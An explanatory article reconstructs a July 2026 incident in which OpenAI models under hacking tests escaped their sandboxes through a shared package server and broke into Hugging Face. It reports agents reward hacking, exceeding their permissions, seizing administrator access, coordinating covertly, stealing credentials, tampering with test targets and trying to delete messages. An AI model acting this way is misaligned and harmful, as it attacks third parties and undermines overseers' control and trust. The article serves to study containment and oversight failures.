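# The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI models under test

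## The incident in outline and the terms needed to follow it

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, without any person directing them to. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing the models on ExploitGym, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Tens of thousands of copies took the test, each meant to work alone on an isolated computer without internet access. However, they shared one server, from which they could fetch software packages. Some copies found that they could leave messages for one another on it, and from 8 July they used flaws in it to reach the internet. There they looked for solutions to the test and clues about its scoring, and guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have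 some. Between 11 and 13 July they got into its live systems and took login credentials, source code and benchmark data, until Hugging Face cut them off.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent of unknown origin had attacked it. OpenAI did not yet know that the agent was its own. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's network prompted an investigation. The two companies found on 20 July that their evidence matched, and OpenAI disclosed its role the next day. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of an "automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization".

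### The parties

OpenAI built and ran the test environment, its models carried out the attack, and its technical report is the fullest account of what happened. Two models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public but ran in the test without the filters that normally stop it from helping with dangerous hacking. The other was an unreleased research model that only a few OpenAI staff used, and that the company had trained to persist at long tasks and work alongside other agents. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), calls this model IM1, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) calls it HPIM. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

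Hugging Face runs a website on which researchers and companies publish AI models, datasets and small web applications known as Spaces. The owner of a dataset can open it to everyone, limit it to approved applicants or keep it private. Many people who write benchmarks put the tasks and accompanying files there, and OpenAI has published datasets on the site too. The agents' guess was therefore reasonable. An agent had made the same guess on 13 May, when it lacked a file for an unrelated exercise and searched Hugging Face as the probable source.

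The guess also turned out to be at least partly right. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the technical timeline that Hugging Face published in late July. According to that timeline, the only customer content the intruders opened was five datasets whose names and files point to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a related hacking benchmark. ExploitGym's developers were not involved in the incident. OpenAI ran their benchmark on its own machines.

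The software company JFrog makes Artifactory, the program OpenAI used to run its package server. Most software relies on ready-made components, called packages, which programmers download from public collections on the internet. OpenAI did not want its agents to contact those collections directly, so it used Artifactory to fetch the packages and keep copies. OpenAI ran its own installation on its own machines, separate from JFrog's cloud service for customers. JFrog reports in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), a statement of 27 July, that it has fixed the flaws OpenAI disclosed to it and released the fix to all customers.

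Modal, a company that rents out computing power, had a smaller part. One of its customers had left an application open to the internet, and on 9 July the agents took it over and used it as a base for the attack. The attack did not compromise Modal's own platform, as Fortune (2026) reported.

METR and Redwood Research are independent research organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. METR also keeps a record of cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that the record held 44 such cases. OpenAI invited METR's Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt to its offices, where they spent six days between late July and mid-August. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs and more than 70,000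 messages and files that agents had exchanged.

METR sets out the limits on their independence. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, supplied all the data and could remove non-public information from their text. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do most of the reading, and they write that they cannot rule out that it misled them. However, they had not seen OpenAI's technical report before both reports were published, so neither simply repeats the other. Hugging Face's reconstruction provides a check from outside OpenAI. The company recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, mostly from logs on the hijacked application at Modal, and compared them with its own platform's logs.

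### Basic terms

An agent is one run of a language model that has a task and tools and works through many steps on its own. A chatbot asked about trains to Lyon suggests one, while an agent given the same request opens the timetable, compares fares, fills in the booking form and tries again if the payment fails. Two agents can run on the same model without having any information about each other. Hugging Face, which saw the attack from outside, refers to "the agent" in its timeline, as if there had been only one, but METR, which had the transcripts, counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages and about 700 that joined the attack.

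Each of these agents had a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep what runs in it away from other systems and the internet. Web browsers also use sandboxes, so that a malicious page cannot read the files on the visitor's disk. OpenAI's sandboxes were virtual computers in a data centre, where an agent could write and run programs. An agent in the ExploitGym test could not open a website directly, but it could request software from the package server, which was connected to the internet, so the isolation depended on that server being secure. Agents also improvised what OpenAI and METR both call the message board on the same server, first by leaving files there and later by creating folders whose names were the messages.

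The agents got out through the package server by exploiting a zero-day, a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. (The maker has had zero days to work on a fix.) Even users who install every update are exposed to such a flaw. The agents found several zero-days in Artifactory and others in Hugging Face's own software. ExploitGym, by contrast, gives an agent a flaw that is already on record and requires only an attack that uses it.

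The agents gained some of their access by using credentials instead of exploiting software flaws. A credential is anything a computer accepts as proof that someone has a right to enter, such as a password. A token is a credential in the form of a long string of characters, which programs use in place of a password. Anyone who holds a token can use it, but only for the access assigned to it. People sometimes publish tokens by accident when they leave them in a file. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset. They belonged to users of the site and allowed the holder to upload material in those users' names. Credentials that agents later took from Hugging Face's own servers gave much wider access. Administrator access, which agents obtained on OpenAI's package server in June, allows the holder to reach everything on a system, create new accounts and change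 what others may do.

Remote code execution means making someone else's computer run commands of the attacker's choosing. Hugging Face's servers open the datasets that users upload, for instance to show a preview of the first rows, and the agents uploaded datasets that exploited flaws in this step. Early on 11 July, one of these datasets caused a server to disclose confidential settings, including credentials, but the agent could not yet run commands on the server. About eleven and a half hours later, another dataset made a server run an agent's command. From then on, the agents could work inside Hugging Face's production systems, the live machines that serve its users.

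Much of what OpenAI and METR write about the agents' reasons comes from the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts or answers. For example, before the first message of 12 May, an agent wrote "Could communicate by uploading note" and then "but likely no". Investigators can learn far more from this reasoning than from a list of commands. The public has seen only a small selection of it, because OpenAI allowed METR to print thirty excerpts word for word and METR had to paraphrase others.

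Reward hacking is earning a high score in a way the designers of the task did not intend. Call centre staff who are paid by the number of calls they finish, for example, may hang up on difficult customers. AI models are prone to reward hacking because developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, whether or not the reward was deserved. OpenAI describes an older program that learned to play a boat-racing game by hitting the same targets repeatedly without finishing the course. In ExploitGym, an agent has to retrieve a flag, a piece of secret data that shows its attack worked, and an automated scorer decides whether it has passed. An agent is reward hacking if it works out the flag some other way, tampers with the scorer, or breaks into another company to learn how to pass.

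### The course of events

The dates below follow the technical report, which gives times in UTC. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the same main steps, based on OpenAI's 5 August talk at Black Hat, a security conference.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first improvised message on the package server, asking for a missing file |
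| 26 May | Agents use the package server to reach the internet for the first time |
| 26 June | Agents taking ExploitGym obtain administrator access to the package server |
| 4 July | The package server breaks down under the agents' activity; OpenAI rebuilds it over the next two days |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
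| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unknown AI agent |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity around the package server |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face establish that they are investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report; METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

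Some accounts appear to contradict each other because they use different time zones or starting points. The agents regained internet access at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, which was late afternoon on 7 July in California. Hugging Face's reconstruction begins on 9 July, two days before anyone entered its systems, because it includes the agents' preparations on the hijacked application at Modal.

The attack was public for five days in July before the attacker was identified. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes", but the company could not tell which model had powered it. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on 20 July, treated the case as one of the first documented cyberattacks led by an AI agent, but the culprit was still unknown. OpenAI (2026) named its own models on Tuesday 21 July, although some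 coverage dates the announcement to the 22nd. That first announcement ran to a few pages and called its findings preliminary. The two reports of 26 August run to 37 and 91 pages, by Fortune's (2026) count, and supply most of the detail now available about what the agents did before and during the attack.

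## The benchmark, the two models and the isolation around them

Security researchers call turning a flaw in a program into a working attack exploitation, and the finished attack an exploit. For instance, a malformed video file may crash the player that opens it, but making the same file run commands on the viewer's computer takes much more work. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) introduced a benchmark for exploitation in May, two months before the incident. Earlier benchmarks that covered exploitation had at most 200 tasks each and mostly used artificial puzzles or ordinary applications.

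The benchmark was designed by the nine academics among the paper's 16 authors. They work at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Germany, Arizona State University, UC Berkeley and UC Santa Barbara. The other seven work at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These companies commented on the design, arranged access to their models and helped with some of the experiments. Anthropic describes ExploitGym as a follow-on to CyberGym, the benchmark whose files the intruders also opened at Hugging Face. A CyberGym task ends once the agent has triggered a known flaw, which is roughly where an ExploitGym task begins. The two benchmarks use many of the same software flaws, so information about one can help with the other.

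### How a task works

ExploitGym's 898 tasks come from real flaws in widely used software. The software's makers had fixed each flaw before it was added to the benchmark. Of the tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs, such as the video tool FFmpeg and the encryption library OpenSSL. Another 185 involve V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The remaining 193 involve the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls what every other program may do.

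An agent starts with the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. By default it does not receive the official fix, which would show the cause. It can send requests to a target, a separate computing environment that runs the flawed program, and can reset the target if an attempt breaks it. The flag is stored on the target where no legitimate user can read it. To get it, the agent has to make the target run code with rights the program should never have granted.

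In one task, GPT-5.4 began with a five-line script that caused only a harmless error in the normal version of V8. It worked out which feature of the script caused the error and altered it until V8 exposed memory that should have stayed private. It then widened this access step by step and finally made V8 start the program that reads out the flag. With the usual defences switched back on, GPT-5.4 could no longer make V8 start that program.

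To pass the published version of the benchmark, an agent must obtain the correct flag by using the flaw it was given. A second AI agent, the judge, reads the record of the run to decide whether it did. Without this check, an agent could pass by finding an easier flaw in the same program or by copying a known exploit. The authors compared two such judges with human experts on 58 runs. One judge agreed with the experts on every run and the other on 56.

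The judge made a large difference to the results. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, captured 226 flags but used the intended flaw for only 157 of them. GPT-5.5 captured 210 and used the intended flaw for 120. In the remaining cases, the agent had usually found a more useful flaw near the one it was studying. More rarely, it had decided that the assigned flaw was useless and looked for another. These agents were still attacking their assigned program, but they had already shown that they would abandon the assigned flaw when it seemed unusable.

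METR learned that OpenAI had left the judge out of its own setup. The agents' instructions still told them to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. In fact, a correct flag would have been enough, however the agent had obtained it. The agents did not know this, and much of their later effort went into trying to deceive the judge.

### Scores in May and since

Wang and colleagues tested seven models with the target's standard defences switched off, giving each model one attempt of up to two hours per task. Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 120 and GPT-5.4 solved 54. None of the other four solved more than 15. They then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on, and the three leading models solved 45, 21 and 3 respectively.

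These figures went out of date quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the general public on 9 July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported that the model scored 24.9% in two hours and 33.7% in six. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a later model and reported its score as 42.4%.

| Published (2026) | Model | Time limit per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.4 | 2 hours | 54 (6.0%) |
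| May | GPT-5.5 | 2 hours | 120 (13.4%) |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview | 2 hours | 157 (17.5%) |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 hours | 24.9% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 hours | 33.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | no six-hour limit | 42.4% |

The later scores come from OpenAI's own tests and are only roughly comparable with the academics' results. In OpenAI's September tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.3% without the six-hour limit, lower than its July score with the limit. A difference of a few points between two rounds of testing therefore means little, but the rise from 13.4% to 42.4% in about four months is far too large to be explained by such variation. Anthropic's models also improved. In the September comparison, a version of Claude Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards scored 30.4%.

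### Tasks that cannot be solved as intended

No model is likely to reach 100%, because some of the flaws cannot produce the attack that the task requires. Many of the flaws were found by fuzzing, in which a program feeds software many unusual inputs until something goes wrong. A crash shows a mistake in the code, but an attacker may only be able to use the mistake to cause the crash again. In one of the July tasks, the flaw affected only data that the program then discarded, so an attacker could not use it to influence anything else.

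Such tasks were hard to remove from the benchmark, because proving that a flaw is exploitable means writing the exploit, which is the difficult work the benchmark is meant to measure. Some of the Linux tasks come from a competition whose entrants had already written working exploits, but most tasks have no known solution. One advantage of this is that a model cannot have memorised an unpublished solution.

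METR reports that the benchmark's developers consider about 30 to 40% of the 898 tasks impossible, or roughly 270 to 360 tasks. This informal estimate comes from a blog post, *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, whose author e-mailed the developers and was told that 60 to 70% were solvable in the benchmark's standard configuration. The paper lists unexploitable flaws among its limitations but gives no count.

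OpenAI found in its own results that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the tasks (22%), despite many attempts. That leaves 700 tasks that at least one model had solved, but the authors estimate that at most about 630 are solvable. If both figures measured the same thing, at least one would have to be wrong.

However, the authors were estimating how many of the specified flaws anyone could exploit given enough skill and time, while OpenAI was counting the tasks that particular models failed. Some of its 198 tasks may be solvable but too hard for those models, and that count can fall as models improve. In May, the models in the paper had together solved 239 tasks, even with some runs extended to six hours, leaving 659 unsolved.

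OpenAI's count may also miss some impossible tasks. Without a judge, an agent that captured the flag through a different flaw would appear to have solved the task, even if the specified flaw was useless. This could explain why OpenAI's number is the lower of the two, but it is an inference, because OpenAI doesn't explain how it checked the answers. On either figure, the July tests gave many agents a task they could pass only by cheating.

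### The internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol

The internal research model is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI trained it to collaborate with other agents and to be persistent, because a model that gives up early is of little use on work that takes hours or days. OpenAI provides an official tool for collaboration, which lets a model start a few subordinate agents, divide a task among them and exchange information while they work. The agents in the ExploitGym runs, however, were supposed to work alone.

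OpenAI never meant to release the research model. As METR understands it, the model was neither a "helpful-only" model, meaning one trained to comply with requests it would normally refuse, nor one that researchers had deliberately made dangerous in order to study it. OpenAI removed some details of the model's training and use from METR's report, and METR did not examine whether the model contributed indirectly to public products, for instance by producing training data for them.

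GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's leading public model at the time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with it, rates its hacking ability as "High", a level at which the company requires additional safeguards. In its most powerful setting, ultra, Sol coordinates four agents by default.

### The safeguards that were off

Several safeguards apply when customers use Sol. OpenAI trained the model to refuse some requests. Separate programs called classifiers check conversations for dangerous content in real time, and another model reviews suspicious ones. In Codex, its programming tool, OpenAI also instructs the model to stay within bounds through a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request). Codex also offers automatic review, in which another model examines risky actions before they take effect.

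In the ExploitGym runs, OpenAI switched off the classifiers, left out the automatic review and used a shorter, more general system prompt. The only remaining restraint was whatever the models had learned in training.

OpenAI wanted to measure the most that its models could do, so that it could decide which safeguards they needed, and the classifiers would have made this impossible. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's normal classifiers on, the classifiers stopped the model before its first action in 88.2% of the tasks, and it made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. This result shows that the classifiers work, but not what the model could do for someone who got around them. The academics therefore also ran their main tests with the classifiers off, under programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic offer to approved security researchers.

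This reasoning applies less well to the system prompt. An instruction to leave other companies' computers alone would not stop a model from attacking its assigned target. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model attacked systems outside its task during ExploitGym runs. In preliminary experiments, the standard Codex setup and system prompt could cut that rate by more than 99% compared with the simpler research prompt. The company has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments, and the result does not show whether the same prompt would have restrained hundreds of agents that were encouraging each other. But it suggests OpenAI could have kept some protection without giving up the measurement.

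OpenAI also gave the agents far more time and computing power than the academics had. It gave some runs budgets large enough to last many days, and let some agents reason at much greater length than its products allow. This too was meant to find the models' upper limit, but it meant that an agent with an impossible task could spend days looking for another way to pass.

### The isolation as OpenAI designed it

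Most of the usual safeguards were off, so OpenAI relied on the test environment to keep the agents away from other systems. Each run had its own container, a sandbox that shares a kernel with its host machine. OpenAI assumed that an agent could not break out of its container and reach the host or the other agents' files. That assumption was risky because ExploitGym's Linux tasks measure almost exactly the skill needed to escape, and GPT-5.5 had already solved 22 of them in May.

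A second layer controlled the network. OpenAI kept these controls separate from the container so that an agent that broke out would still have no direct connection to the internet. On 9 July, the controls blocked an agent that had escaped into the surrounding virtual machine. But the layer could fully isolate the agents only if none of the systems they were still allowed to contact could forward a request to the internet.

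The package server was one such system. Wang and colleagues had faced the same problem in their own experiments, since agents often need to install software before they can start work. Their relay let agents connect only to a short list of outside addresses, mainly public package collections, to reduce the security risk and stop agents from searching the web for answers. OpenAI's design was stricter in one respect, because its agents were supposed to get packages only through the package server.

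OpenAI was thus relying on a large, complicated program to do nothing for the agents except deliver packages. It had to assume that the program had no unknown flaw that would let an agent send other requests through it, even though the test was meant to measure how well OpenAI's models could attack software. The package server also stored prebuilt copies of target programs for some of the company's hacking tests, so an agent that gained control of it might be able to tamper with the test as well.

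Until the rebuild in early July, many of OpenAI's research runs logged in to the Artifactory server with the same credentials. This was convenient and seemed harmless as long as the credentials only allowed an agent to fetch packages. But Artifactory is not designed to hide one user's activity from another, and agents with ordinary access could leave traces that others could read. The separate containers therefore kept the agents apart only if none of them used the server to communicate. They needed no software flaw to do so, and removing the shared credentials in July did not prevent it, because the agents still had to fetch their packages from the same server.

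OpenAI writes that the controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time, and that it had to balance security against the needs of research. Models in some research runs could also read web pages through a monitored service called WebCache, and the rules varied by type of run.

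## How the agents reached the internet, May to July 2026

Agents were using the package server in unintended ways well before the July hacking tests. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the first arbitrary file that an agent wrote there to 20 April. The earliest attempt that the company describes to get out through the server came on 8 May, from an agent in training whose task was to complete a spreadsheet.

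### Missing files in May

The spreadsheet task was impossible because of a mistake by OpenAI. It referred to documents on Google Drive, which the agent could not open because its sandbox had no internet access. After reasoning about the task for a long time, the agent attacked the package server, one of the few tools it had. It tried server-side request forgery, which means getting a server to send a request that the attacker cannot send directly. The package server was an obvious target because it fetched things from the internet for agents. The attempt failed, but the agent learned that it could write files to the server, according to Willison's notes on OpenAI's Black Hat talk.

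On 12 May, an agent in another training run needed a protein database file it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in a different sandbox might have the file, and left a note on the package server asking for it. The agent did not need a software flaw to do this, because the login that many runs shared for fetching packages also let them write to the server. JFrog describes the login as an upload credential "left behind", which suggests an oversight, but OpenAI writes that it issued the login on purpose. Either way, the login gave agents more access than they needed to install software, and this broke the separation between runs.

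The next day, another agent in the same training experiment needed the same file. Unlike the training run of 8 May, this experiment had internet access through WebCache. When the agent's searches found nothing, it tried Hugging Face, two months before the break-in there. It used a login token that belonged to one of the site's users and was already exposed on the internet.

On 26 May, agents succeeded with the method that had failed on 8 May. Drawing partly on information from the message board, they exploited a flaw that let them make the package server send requests to the internet for them. OpenAI had given the server internet access only for downloading packages, but no effective control limited it to that use. It is unclear how freely the agents could choose their destinations at first. In its report's timeline, OpenAI states that they could reach arbitrary outside computers from 26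 May, but lists their first request to an "arbitrary destination" under 4 June.

Other agents got further on the same evening through WebCache. They were looking for a particular file and had found six exposed Hugging Face tokens. In less than 80 minutes, they used the tokens to upload a file to Hugging Face, request access to two restricted benchmark datasets and set up a small web application that forwarded their requests to other sites. They used the application to search Google for the missing file, and then to set up a second one like it under a different user's account. WebCache was supposed to give agents web content under central controls, but those controls did not stop them from uploading a file and creating applications on Hugging Face. The episode took place in an unrelated research run, and OpenAI has found no evidence connecting it to the July intrusion.

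### Administrator rights in June

OpenAI began training a new experimental model on 11 June. Willison's notes describe it as "highly persistent", which is also how METR describes the research model that later led the attack, so the two are probably the same. The new model had access to the same package server and could benefit from the messages earlier models had left there, so a method that one agent discovered in May could help it.

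On 12 June, agents made the server send a request to itself and pass back the reply. They learned only which version of the software was running, but the method was more useful than that result because programs often accept requests from their own machine that they would refuse from outside. On the morning of 26 June, agents began explaining to each other on the message board how to make the server send requests.

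That evening, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the server through a previously unknown flaw in how it renewed login tokens. The server did not properly check whether a token was genuine, and it gave a valid administrator token to an agent using "reader", the ordinary shared account meant for fetching packages. "Holy shit reader is ADMIN?" the agent wrote in its chain of thought, which OpenAI quotes in its plain-language summary.

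Within about 20 minutes, agents had created two administrator accounts, so they could get back in without the original token. By 29 June they had also installed add-ons that let them run commands on the server, which gave them control of the OpenAI software they had been sending requests through. A monitoring alert led staff to some of this activity on 27 June, but the staff let the test continue. The agents overloaded the server, and it broke down on 4 July.

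### What the rebuild closed and left open

While restoring the server, OpenAI's security staff found an unauthorised account and the agents' add-ons. They took the server offline and had a new installation running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July. Replacing the old installation erased the message board. The staff also removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the functions the agents had used to become administrators, and restricted the kinds of requests that agents could make. OpenAI reported the token flaw to JFrog the same day. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed that afternoon.

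These measures dealt mainly with the takeover, which was what the staff had found. The server still had its own internet connection and still fetched outside material when an agent asked, as it was designed to. OpenAI writes that it did not yet understand what the earlier internet access meant for containing the agents. The new server also let anyone on the network create folders without logging in, so removing the shared login did not stop agents from leaving messages.

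JFrog praises the speed of the repair, writing that OpenAI was running "a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event". JFrog does not identify that event, but the description fits the dates of the rebuild. Soon afterwards, the agents used a flaw that no patch covered.

A new server also could not change what the research model had learned. OpenAI had trained the model during the weeks when both the message board and the route to the internet were working. The company later reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the model and found that agents probed their surroundings for weaknesses more as the run went on, especially when their normal tools were missing or broken. Some earned a reward by doing so. One agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with an exact time of last update, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent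 found that its browser had unrestricted rights on the machine, used them to take control and changed the time. The training process counted this as a success, which made similar behaviour more likely.

In its summary, OpenAI says only that this training "may have contributed" to what the model did in July. The caution is reasonable, since the fact that the model probed more often as training went on does not show what caused a particular attack. But the model had at least practised the general approach, and a rebuilt server gave it something new to probe.

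### The escape of 8 and 9 July

OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The earliest runs that METR examined started at about 21:00 UTC, and agents reached an outside website again roughly three hours later, at 00:06 on 8 July. This speed does not by itself show that the model had learned the route in training, because OpenAI was starting tens of thousands of agents and only one had to find a way through.

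The website was the public bug tracker of Chromium, the open-source project on which Google's Chrome browser is based. OpenAI does not explain why the agents chose it, but they were probably looking for help with their tasks, since many ExploitGym tasks concern flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and developers discuss such flaws on bug trackers. The agents reached the site by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the package server, separate from the one OpenAI had reported to JFrog two days earlier. They then tried to fetch material from Hugging Face in the same way.

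At first, the package server let the agents fetch pages but gave them little control over the form of their requests. On 9 July they got around this limit by combining the server with public web tools, including one that takes screenshots of websites. The application at Modal that they hijacked that morning was even more convenient. METR notes that the agents already had full internet access through the package server by then, so the exposed application did not cause the escape.

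Two agents also broke out of their containers on 9 July. The first gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox while working on an ExploitGym task. Later that night, a second agent independently did the same. OpenAI had assumed that the containers would hold.

The second agent then tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's separate network controls blocked it. The agent instead reached the internet by exploiting some of the package server's functions.

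The clearest evidence of the design flaw is that the same agent, on the same night, could not reach the internet directly but could reach it through a service that OpenAI had left accessible. Agents had to be able to contact the package server, and the server had to be able to contact the internet. Each permission made sense separately, but together they gave agents a route out. A sandbox with no direct internet access is only as isolated as the shared services it can reach. OpenAI came to the same conclusion in August, writing that its restriction "proved insufficient when workloads can reach and exploit shared services".

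The server was itself a safety measure, but it concentrated the risk in one program that many training runs and tests shared. OpenAI could have closed the route by stocking a server with approved packages and giving it no outside connection, although agents could then have installed only those packages. Agents could still have left each other messages on that server if they were able to write to it.

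In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers argue that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The package server's history gives this view some support. After OpenAI repaired the flaw it knew about, the agents found another within two days of the new server's start. However, the repair left the server's outside connection in place, so it was a weak test of stricter isolation.

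### The flaws and their disclosure to JFrog

The agents kept finding flaws in the server after they had reached the internet. From 9 July, they used one to replace the server's stored copy of a trusted test program with their own version. They did this to try to get OpenAI's systems to load it as the target of a task, which would have made the task easy. OpenAI confirmed the replacement but found no sign that any run had used it. On 13 July, agents used a flaw in the handling of packages for the programming language Ruby to run commands on the server and steal the key it used to sign login tokens. They could then create administrator credentials, a week after the rebuild had removed their earlier ones.

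On 27 July, three weeks after OpenAI had reported the token flaw, JFrog published it together with 12 others. By 28 August, JFrog's public list of security advisories contained 43 newly published flaws in Artifactory, compared with nine published between the start of 2024 and 26 July 2026. At least six of the 43 could make the server send requests to addresses it was not supposed to contact. Most of these were in the parts that handle different types of package. This helps to explain why blocking one route did so little, since a program that fetches many types of package has many places where a check on the destination can fail. OpenAI's report does not identify which of these flaws let the agents out on 8 July.

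The agents did not find all 43 flaws during the incident. Willison (2026) counted eight that JFrog credited to OpenAI in the release notes of a corrected version, and OpenAI's models found some of the flaws in a deliberate review afterwards. JFrog rates only one of the 43 as critical. Under the default settings, that flaw could let someone without a login become an administrator. JFrog published it two days after OpenAI's technical report. The list is better evidence about the server than about the agents, because it shows that OpenAI had relied for isolation on a program with dozens of flaws that nobody had yet made public.

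### OpenAI's first account and the fuller one

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July left out most of this history. It described a "highly isolated environment" and a single unknown flaw in an unnamed package server, but did not mention the events of May and June, the takeover of the server or the message board. On 28 July OpenAI named Artifactory and added, correctly, that the test had not given the models direct internet access, though the agents had not needed it. The Black Hat talk of 5 August traced the behaviour back to training runs in May, and the technical report of 26 August supplied most of the remaining detail.

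The accounts also differ on how the agents reached the internet. According to the July announcement, the models moved through OpenAI's research environment until they reached a machine with internet access. According to the August report, the package server itself had internet access and forwarded the agents' requests, so they did not need to take over a series of machines on 8 July.

In July, OpenAI wrote that its models had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" while running with reduced safeguards against hacking. That describes the July agents, but it does not explain the behaviour of the May agents, which were asked to complete a spreadsheet and find a protein file. One of them attacked the package server and another used a stranger's token, although neither task called for hacking. A hacking benchmark therefore cannot have started the behaviour, though it may have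 made it more dangerous.

The evidence for May and June is thinner than for July and comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The company asked METR to look at events from 26 June onwards, and METR saw only one transcript from before the rebuild, that of the agent believed to have first gained administrator access. That transcript supports OpenAI's account of that day and shows that agents were already using a message board. JFrog's advisories independently confirm that the server had a flaw of the kind OpenAI describes. OpenAI is the only public source for the spreadsheet, the missing protein file and the first internet access. The company has little reason to invent such episodes, since they make its July announcement look incomplete, but it may not have found every earlier case. In October, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had rated two further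 incidents as critical but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened.

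## How about 1,200 separate runs came to work together

The evidence for the week from 7 July is much fuller because investigators from METR and Redwood Research examined it. Most of what the public knows about how the agents cooperated comes from their report.

### What the investigators could see

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had picked and soon received about 200 more. On the second visit, METR tested how much was missing by taking 100 random messages from the message board and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and at first the investigators could trace only three of these to an agent. OpenAI repeated the test with more messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

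The company then invited the investigators back for a third visit and gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for ExploitGym runs between 7 and 13 July that mentioned the board's location on the package server. With the earlier transcripts, this made about 1,300. METR could now trace 93 out of 100 messages to the exact action that had sent them, and another six to an agent in the set. It estimates that the final transcripts capture slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Without the third visit, the report would have covered about a third as much of that activity.

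The messages come from a copy of the board that OpenAI made on 20 July. Agents had administrator access to the package server again by then, so they could have altered the board before OpenAI copied it. METR saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed, and it thinks significant changes are unlikely.

The transcript analysis is a weaker point, because the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. One copy missed a large part of the data for an early graph, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts.

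Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one run, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. The copy of Sol that summarised the run did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked a second copy to check, it replied that the first copy might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since other agents on the board had approved it. METR did not catch Sol lying but is not confident that it would have noticed if Sol had lied.

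The message counts depend mainly on simple text patterns, and the investigators read many of the messages themselves, so these parts of the report are more reliable than its judgements about how well organised the agents were. METR warns that Sol may have exaggerated the agents' coordination. The figure of about 700 attackers also comes from Sol's classification of the transcripts.

### The terms and their critics

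METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration. The seventh, which OpenAI asked for, was whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

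METR had set a much higher standard for a full investigation. The Decoder reported that METR wanted independent researchers to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour and search the training data, which could take weeks or months. But the investigators could not run the research model. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 28 July that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access", and told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not use the model either.

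Commenters on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss the risks of AI, criticized these terms under the post that announced the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. One wrote that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because METR's access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill. Another pointed out that using Sol to read the records would fail badly if the models really were conspiring. A third objected that agents were already coordinating when the agreed period began, and said the investigators should have asked for the earlier records and withdrawn if OpenAI refused.

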